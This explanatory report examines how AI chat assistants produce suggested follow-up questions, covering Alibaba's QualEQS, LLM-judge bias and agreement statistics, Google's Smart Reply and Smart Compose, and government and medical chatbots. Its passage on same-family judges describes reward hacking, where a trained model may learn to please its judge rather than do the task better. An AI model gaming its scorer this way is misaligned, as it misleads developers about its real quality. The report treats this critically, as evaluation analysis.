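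It is also unclear from the table how much the clicks helped. Imitating the clicked sets raised Qwen3-4B's share of answerable suggestions from 62 to 82 percent and barely changed its results on the other two criteria. But those sets were written by Qwen-Flash, which was already much better at the task, so Qwen3-4B might have improved as much by imitating sets that nobody had clicked. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

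Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached 51.9 percent, so the two stages worked far better together than either did alone. Adding the conversations without clicks raised the success rate from 76.9 to 86.1 percent. Sun and colleagues credit this gain to their selection method, but about half of it came from having more conversations to train on, since a separate test that used all of those conversations without selection reached 81.6 percent.

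The 500 messages were cleaner than what shoppers normally type, because annotators had removed any that were unclear, full of serious spelling mistakes or only one word long. Suggestions could help most with the removed messages, but the model would also have to guess what they meant, so QualEQS would probably do worse on unfiltered messages.

### Why the failures come in groups

QualEQS's suggestions were good 90.6 percent of the time. If each suggestion had the same independent chance of being good, all three would be good in about 74 percent of conversations (0.906³). The actual figure was 86.1 percent, so the bad suggestions must have clustered in fewer conversations.

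QualEQS produced about 28 bad suggestions per 100 conversations, all in just 14 of those conversations. On average, two of the three suggestions in those 14 were bad. Sets with three bad suggestions were about as common as sets with one.

GPT-5 mini's failures clustered even more. Its two percentages imply that at least 26 percent of messages got no good suggestion. A single repeated error could cause this, such as writing all three questions from the assistant's point of view, which the judge counts as a failure of answerability.

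When faulty suggestions cluster in the same conversations, a company that filters suggestions before displaying them would remove nothing from most conversations, but would often leave one suggestion or none in the faulty ones. Asking the same model for replacements might not help, because whatever caused the first failures would still be there.

One likely source of clusters is the platform itself. QualEQS did well on recommendations, product questions and small talk, but less well on questions about the platform, which could include how returns or vouchers work. Sun and colleagues don't say why. A language model can learn about routers from public text, but it can't reliably know one shop's current rules unless the developer supplies them. The scoring model has the same limitation, so it may not be able to teach the smaller model those rules.

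### Four models from one family

The model that wrote the first suggestions, the small model that learned from them, the scoring model and the final judge all came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The judge may therefore have favoured suggestions from related models.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers. Each family's judge gave its own family's answers more support than the other judges gave them, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (7.6 for Qwen). However, the researchers tested older models, and Alibaba's judge applied fixed criteria instead of choosing between two companies' suggestions.

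Fixed criteria seem to reduce judges' bias toward their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that judges were less biased when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they compared pairs, though some bias remained even with criteria that a program could verify. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model showed only a mild preference. On three tests, it wrongly passed its own failures 5 to 8 percent more often than failures by unrelated models.

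A bias of that size could account for some of Qwen-Flash's five-point lead over GPT-4.1 mini. But it can't explain why QualEQS did so much better than the untrained Qwen3-4B, since both models are from the same family as the judge.

A more serious problem is that the scoring model used in training and the final judge probably had the same judging instructions, since Sun and colleagues printed only one set. QualEQS may therefore have learned both what makes a good suggestion and what Qwen models rate highly.

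Some evidence suggests that judges reward this kind of resemblance. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the judges, each favored the model trained on its own answers, giving it a win rate that averaged roughly 25 percent above the mean of the two judges' figures for that model. The effect almost vanished when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

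Pombal and colleagues expect a judge's bias toward models from its own family to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but they haven't tested this in training. They did find that a panel of judges from five families was less biased than its members, but still biased. Judging QualEQS with such a panel would have made the 86.1 percent figure more convincing.

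### What 90.4 percent agreement means

Sun and colleagues also compared the judge with people. On 500 randomly chosen suggestions, the two agreed 90.4 percent of the time.

That sounds high, but its meaning depends on how many of the suggestions were good. If nearly all of them were, a judge that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, takes this into account:

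κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

If people and the judge each approved half of the sample, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.81, a strong result. If they each approved 90.6 percent, the share of good suggestions from QualEQS, p_e would be 0.83 and kappa only 0.44. In that case, a judge that approved every suggestion would have agreed with people slightly more often than Qwen3-Max did. Sun and colleagues don't report these approval rates, so either kappa is possible.

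This is a common weakness in tests of AI judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined 21 judges and found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for all of them. On a widely used set of comparisons, the gap was 34 to 41 percentage points.

The judge also disagreed with people about as often (9.6 percent) as it found failures in QualEQS (9.4 percent). If it disagreed with people equally often on QualEQS's suggestions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 19 percent, depending on whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. The evidence for an improvement over the untrained model is stronger. The share of good suggestions rose by 37 percentage points, and errors of this size couldn't produce that gap unless the judge was much less accurate on the trained model's suggestions.

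### More chats and more sales

In the live test, which didn't depend on the judge's opinion, QualEQS had 6.81 percent more chat users and 12.81 percent higher sales value than a simpler version trained with reinforcement learning. Among the versions tested live, those with better scores on the 500 messages also did better with shoppers.

This supports the use of automatic scoring, but Sun and colleagues compared only three versions. Three versions would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six, so the "strong positive correlation" they report needs more evidence.

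The rise in users is also hard to interpret. The total counts each person once if they took part in at least one chat. People who see a follow-up suggestion have normally already sent a message, so they are already in the total and a better suggestion shouldn't raise it. The assistant might also show suggestions before the first message, which would explain the increase.

Sales reflect what shoppers want better than clicks do, since people don't usually buy something only out of curiosity. But a few expensive orders can move the total, and a suggestion that helps someone avoid an unsuitable purchase adds nothing to it. The system's title emphasizes quality over clicks, yet Alibaba still measured its success with real shoppers by how much they chatted and spent. To measure quality directly, Alibaba could have had people read a sample of the conversations that followed a click and check whether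 the assistant answered the suggested question correctly.

### Searching the shop before suggesting

Some of the same researchers later built a system that tries out a suggested search before showing it (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *QueryAgent-R1*). It suggests the single search that a shopping app displays in its empty search bar. They warn that such suggestions can get many clicks but few purchases when the products they lead to disappoint people.

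Their model drafts a search, runs it on a collection of four million real products, and can revise it based on the results. This tests whether the search is answerable, which would otherwise be a guess. For example, a search for a router that needs no power would return nothing suitable, so the model could revise it.

In a week-long live test on 1 percent of traffic, clicks on the suggested searches rose by 2.9 percent, the rate of resulting orders by 3.1 percent and total sales value by 4.9 percent. However, the training reward was again based on shoppers' past behaviour. It was higher when the suggested search matched one the shopper had made or clicked, and when its results included products the shopper had clicked.

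Trying out searches also takes time. The slowest 1 percent of requests took about two seconds or more with the full system, compared with 0.14 seconds for a version that wrote a search without looking at any products. Alibaba avoids the delay by preparing the searches in advance, which it can do because they depend on what a shopper did earlier. A follow-up suggestion depends on an answer the assistant has just written, so Alibaba couldn't prepare it in advance.

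## Gmail's Smart Reply and later fixed lists: suggestions that people approve in advance

A company can draw up a list of suggestions in advance and let the model choose only from that list. The best-documented early example is Smart Reply, which Google launched in November 2015 in Inbox, an email app for Gmail users. Smart Reply displayed three short replies under an incoming email, and the user could send one with a couple of taps. The replies went to another person rather than a chatbot, but like suggested follow-up questions, they were written in the user's voice, and Google couldn't read each one before showing it.

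Kannan, Kurach and colleagues explain in *Smart Reply* (2016) why they didn't let their neural network write freely. It had learned from real emails, so its most probable reply might contain a mistake ("your the best!"), sound too familiar ("thanks hon!") or be rude ("Leave me alone"). Banning individual words would catch swearing but not offensive replies made up of ordinary words. Writing a rule for each common situation wouldn't work either, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), because people write in too many different ways.

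### How Smart Reply chose from its list

Google built the list from the few million sentences that appeared most often in users' replies, after removing identifying details. Software first removed small differences in wording, so "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as the same message.

The researchers then grouped the replies by meaning. They defined about 100 groups, such as thanks, and gave each one three to five examples. The software linked replies that shared words or short phrases and passed the group labels along the links. It then treated 100 of the replies that still had no group as possible new groups, and repeated the process until it found no more new groups. Human raters judged whether the strongest members of each group belonged there.

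In that check, the raters confirmed that "Thanks!" was a way of saying thank you, but Kannan and colleagues don't mention asking them whether a reply was polite or whether anyone would want to send it.

When an email arrived, the network estimated how likely each permitted reply was by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

P(reply | email) = P(first word | email) × P(second word | email, first word) × …

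Scoring the whole list this way would have taken too long, so Google stored it as a tree in which replies with the same beginning shared a branch. The system built replies one word at a time and kept only the most probable beginnings that matched a branch. Suppose the list contained only "Yes, I can", "Yes, I'll be there" and "Sorry, I can't". Even if "Yup" were the most probable first word, the system would drop it because no reply on the list starts with it. When the system kept 16 beginnings at each step, its best reply matched the one from scoring the whole list 93 percent of the time.

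The system also lowered the scores of replies that would suit almost any email. An early prototype had suggested "I love you" in response to nearly everything, because the phrase is so common that it was a safe guess. Approving the wording in advance wouldn't have prevented this, since the phrase was only wrong in context, and "i love you" was one of the groups the researchers had defined.

The prototype also tended to offer three versions of the same reply, such as "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." The finished system went down the ranking and skipped any reply from a group it had already used.

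Gmail used a separate, faster network to determine whether to show suggestions. Google trained it on data about which emails people answered on their phones, and used it to screen out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. Only about 11 percent of messages got suggestions.

### Too many ways to say yes

The network scored positive replies much higher than refusals such as "I can't make it". Kannan and colleagues think this is because people writing emails agree more often than they refuse, and may word refusals less directly. The list contained plenty of refusals, but users would rarely have seen them.

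Google added a rule to correct this. If the top two replies included a clearly positive one and none of the top three was negative, the system searched the negative replies separately and put the best one in third place. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it then offered "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can", which still mean much the same thing, followed by "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

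A chatbot with an approved list of questions could have a similar problem. Staff might include several critical questions about a product, but a ranking model trained on clicks might never show them.

People used Smart Reply for 10 percent of the replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices. By May 2017 the figure was about 12 percent, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017). In one day, the system produced 12,900 different suggestions from 376 groups, and users chose 32 percent of the suggestions and 83 percent of the groups at least once, so five or ten stock replies would have been far too few. When Google turned off the measures for variety, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5 percent. The test turned off both the rule against repeated meanings and the rule about refusals, so it doesn't show how much the refusals contributed.

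A fixed list also saves computing time. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that calculated an embedding for every permitted reply in advance, so that only the email needed processing when it arrived. This version had the opposite bias to the prototype, favouring long, specific replies, so the researchers had to adjust the scores to bring back generic ones such as "Yes, I did."

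### The ban on "him" and "her"

Smart Compose, which Google introduced in Gmail in May 2018, completes sentences as the user types instead of choosing from a list. In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the system suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that the system suggested "her" when the person was a nurse. Both suggested questions assumed a gender that the user hadn't stated.

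The team of about 15 people tried several solutions, but none removed the bias well enough, so they blocked every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. The block affected fewer than 1 percent of cases. Google also changed Smart Reply's list under the same policy.

Staff can delete offending entries from a fixed list and check that none are left, but when a model writes suggestions freely, they need a filter that recognises the problem each time. That's easy for a few pronouns but harder for an assumption that can take many forms, such as the false ones in Google's suggested questions about medicines. Google's filters also blocked slurs, mentions of tragic events and the names of its business rivals, though blocking rivals' names presumably protected Google more than its users.

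### When the user becomes the reviewer

Google has since moved beyond stock replies, explaining in *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) that people sometimes wanted to write more than "Sounds good to me!" In January 2026 it introduced Suggested Replies, which draft a response in the user's style. According to *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the user can refine the draft "before giving it your approval". Google's raters can't have seen the draft's wording beforehand, so the user has to catch any mistakes.

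Even experts are unreliable at catching errors in suggested replies. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

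A suggested question is much shorter than a medical reply, so a reviewer might find its faults more easily. But most people who click on suggested questions know less about the subject than a doctor does, and they have less reason to be careful.

Reviewing AI drafts takes time even when the review works. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world trials had to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

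### Approved questions in chatbots

Organisations rarely publish who approves their chatbots' suggested questions or how often they check them. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet gives a partial account for Hej Aftonbladet, a chatbot that uses the newspaper's own articles to answer questions. Schori writes in *What do YOU want to know?* that the newspaper chooses "top of mind" questions using Google trends and the newsroom's judgment. The most popular prewritten questions were about football and celebrity relationships, not war or politics.

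Schori doesn't give a schedule for updating the questions or say how many questions the editors reject. Visitors can try the chatbot without logging in, but apparently need to log in to ask their own questions. If so, visitors who don't log in can ask only the questions the editors chose, so what the editors leave out matters more.

Adobe's conference assistant is still the clearest example of people reviewing suggestions before users see them, but it only had to cover a few days of sessions and speakers. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's guidance, has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages. Its developers say in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) that they can't make fixes for particular queries, because every improvement has to work across the whole site.

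In GOV.UK Chat, the model picks from a closed set of ways to respond, such as returning a greeting or handling a request for advice, and then writes the answer. In August 2026 the team was still working on how to help people ask a first question, especially those with little experience of AI, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

ChatLab, which sells chatbots for websites, lets its customers choose between static and generated buttons. According to ChatLab's *Dynamic suggested follow-ups*, generated buttons replace the static questions as a conversation progresses. A visitor who asks about returns might see "When is the refund paid?" ChatLab warns that the generated buttons are "not guaranteed fixed answer choices". Customers can still influence them, for example by telling the model always to include a question about pricing.

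### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list contains only wording that people have approved, but it can't reflect the details of a particular conversation, and its entries go out of date. For example, the British State Pension age is rising gradually from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028. The question "What can I claim when I reach State Pension age at 66?" would have been accurate when staff approved it but would later contain a false assumption. Adobe's expiry dates are one solution, but only if someone can predict when a question will go out of date.

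A list also reflects what its writers think matters. Hospitals have long seen this with question prompt lists, which suggest questions for patients to ask at an appointment. Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists*, reviewed 57 studies and noted that research has linked such lists to patients asking more questions.

*Adapting and Validating a Patient Prompt List* shows how experts decided which questions to include in a list for men with prostate cancer. The researchers kept "Which treatment have other men in my situation selected?" but deleted "What caused my problem?", which had only 50 percent agreement among the experts. That was a reasonable choice for a list about treatment, but a patient who wanted to know about the cause would have to think of the question himself.

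The time experts have available limits the length of such lists. For CanAnswer, a chatbot about colorectal cancer, a medical team gathered questions from screening staff, GPT-4 and patients' conversations with doctors, then settled on 24. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a doctor, two chief nurses and five researchers checked the questions and answers.

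### Why people can't review every new suggestion

In a four-week test of GOV.UK Chat, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). If the chatbot had shown three suggestions under each answer, reviewers would have had about 8,000 to read. At one a minute, roughly the pace of the judges who rated Bing's suggestions, that would have taken more than 130 hours. Users would also have had to wait for a reviewer before seeing any suggestions.

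Reviewing a sample is more practical. In an earlier trial on the web, the GOV.UK team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. A sample can reveal common faults but gives little information about rare ones. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen suggestions and find nothing wrong, up to 0.3 percent of all suggestions, or 3,000 in every million, could still be faulty (at 95 percent confidence). Automatic scoring can cover every suggestion, but its accuracy is limited by the scoring model.

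Templates let a reviewer approve many questions at once. "What are the side effects of [medicine]?" makes sense with any medicine in the slot. "Why did the maker recall [medicine]?" may look equally harmless to a reviewer whose example is a recalled medicine, but it would falsely imply that most other medicines had been recalled. Reviewers therefore need to consider every value the system could insert. Celonis's templates could cause the same problem.

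Other mixed designs let a model choose or arrange material that people have written. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* presents a sketch from a British government team in which someone asks about the State Pension age. The chatbot answers, then offers next steps based on GOV.UK's guide to planning for retirement, such as checking how much pension they will get. Because staff already maintain the guide, nobody would need to keep a separate list up to date.

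*Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) describes a chatbot that questions patients using prepared forms. A model groups related questions so the chatbot can ask them together, and fixed rules determine what it asks next. For instance, a patient who has quit smoking gets extra questions about quitting. This works because the clinic knows in advance what it needs to find out, whereas a chatbot that suggests questions has to guess what the user wants to know.

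### The nearest thing to a comparison

No published study appears to have compared an approved list, a mixed design and free generation in the same chatbot with real users. Yuan and colleagues come closest. They produced follow-up questions for CanAnswer in four ways and asked three doctors, each with at least 25 years of experience, to rate them from 1 to 7:

| Source of the follow-up question | Relevance | Depth | Correctness |
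|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, guided by patients' questions grouped with BERTopic | 5.71 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o, guided by patients' questions grouped with KMeans | 5.04 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4o alone | 5.14 | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| Existing questions verified by doctors | 2.03 | 1.99 | 3.95 |

BERTopic and KMeans both sort text by topic. In the version Yuan and colleagues adopted, the system finds the topic of the user's question and retrieves up to ten similar questions that real patients have asked doctors. GPT-4o then writes a new question based on these and the conversation so far.

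The verified questions did badly, possibly because of how the system chose them. It selected them by the diseases the user had mentioned, which are a poor guide to what the user wants to know next. The relevance ratings averaged 2.03 and varied almost as much as ratings with that average can. If the doctors kept to the scale, they must have given most of these questions a 1 and about one in six a 7. Some of the verified questions were apparently excellent follow-ups, and a better selection method might have found more.

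The study also doesn't address the main argument for a fixed list, because the researchers didn't count harmful or misleading questions. They had only three raters and 24 starting questions, so they would probably have missed rare ones anyway.

CanAnswer still uses its 2,048 verified questions, but as autocomplete. When someone starts typing, it shows up to five questions that begin the same way. The user's words narrow the list, so the system doesn't have to predict what the user will ask next.
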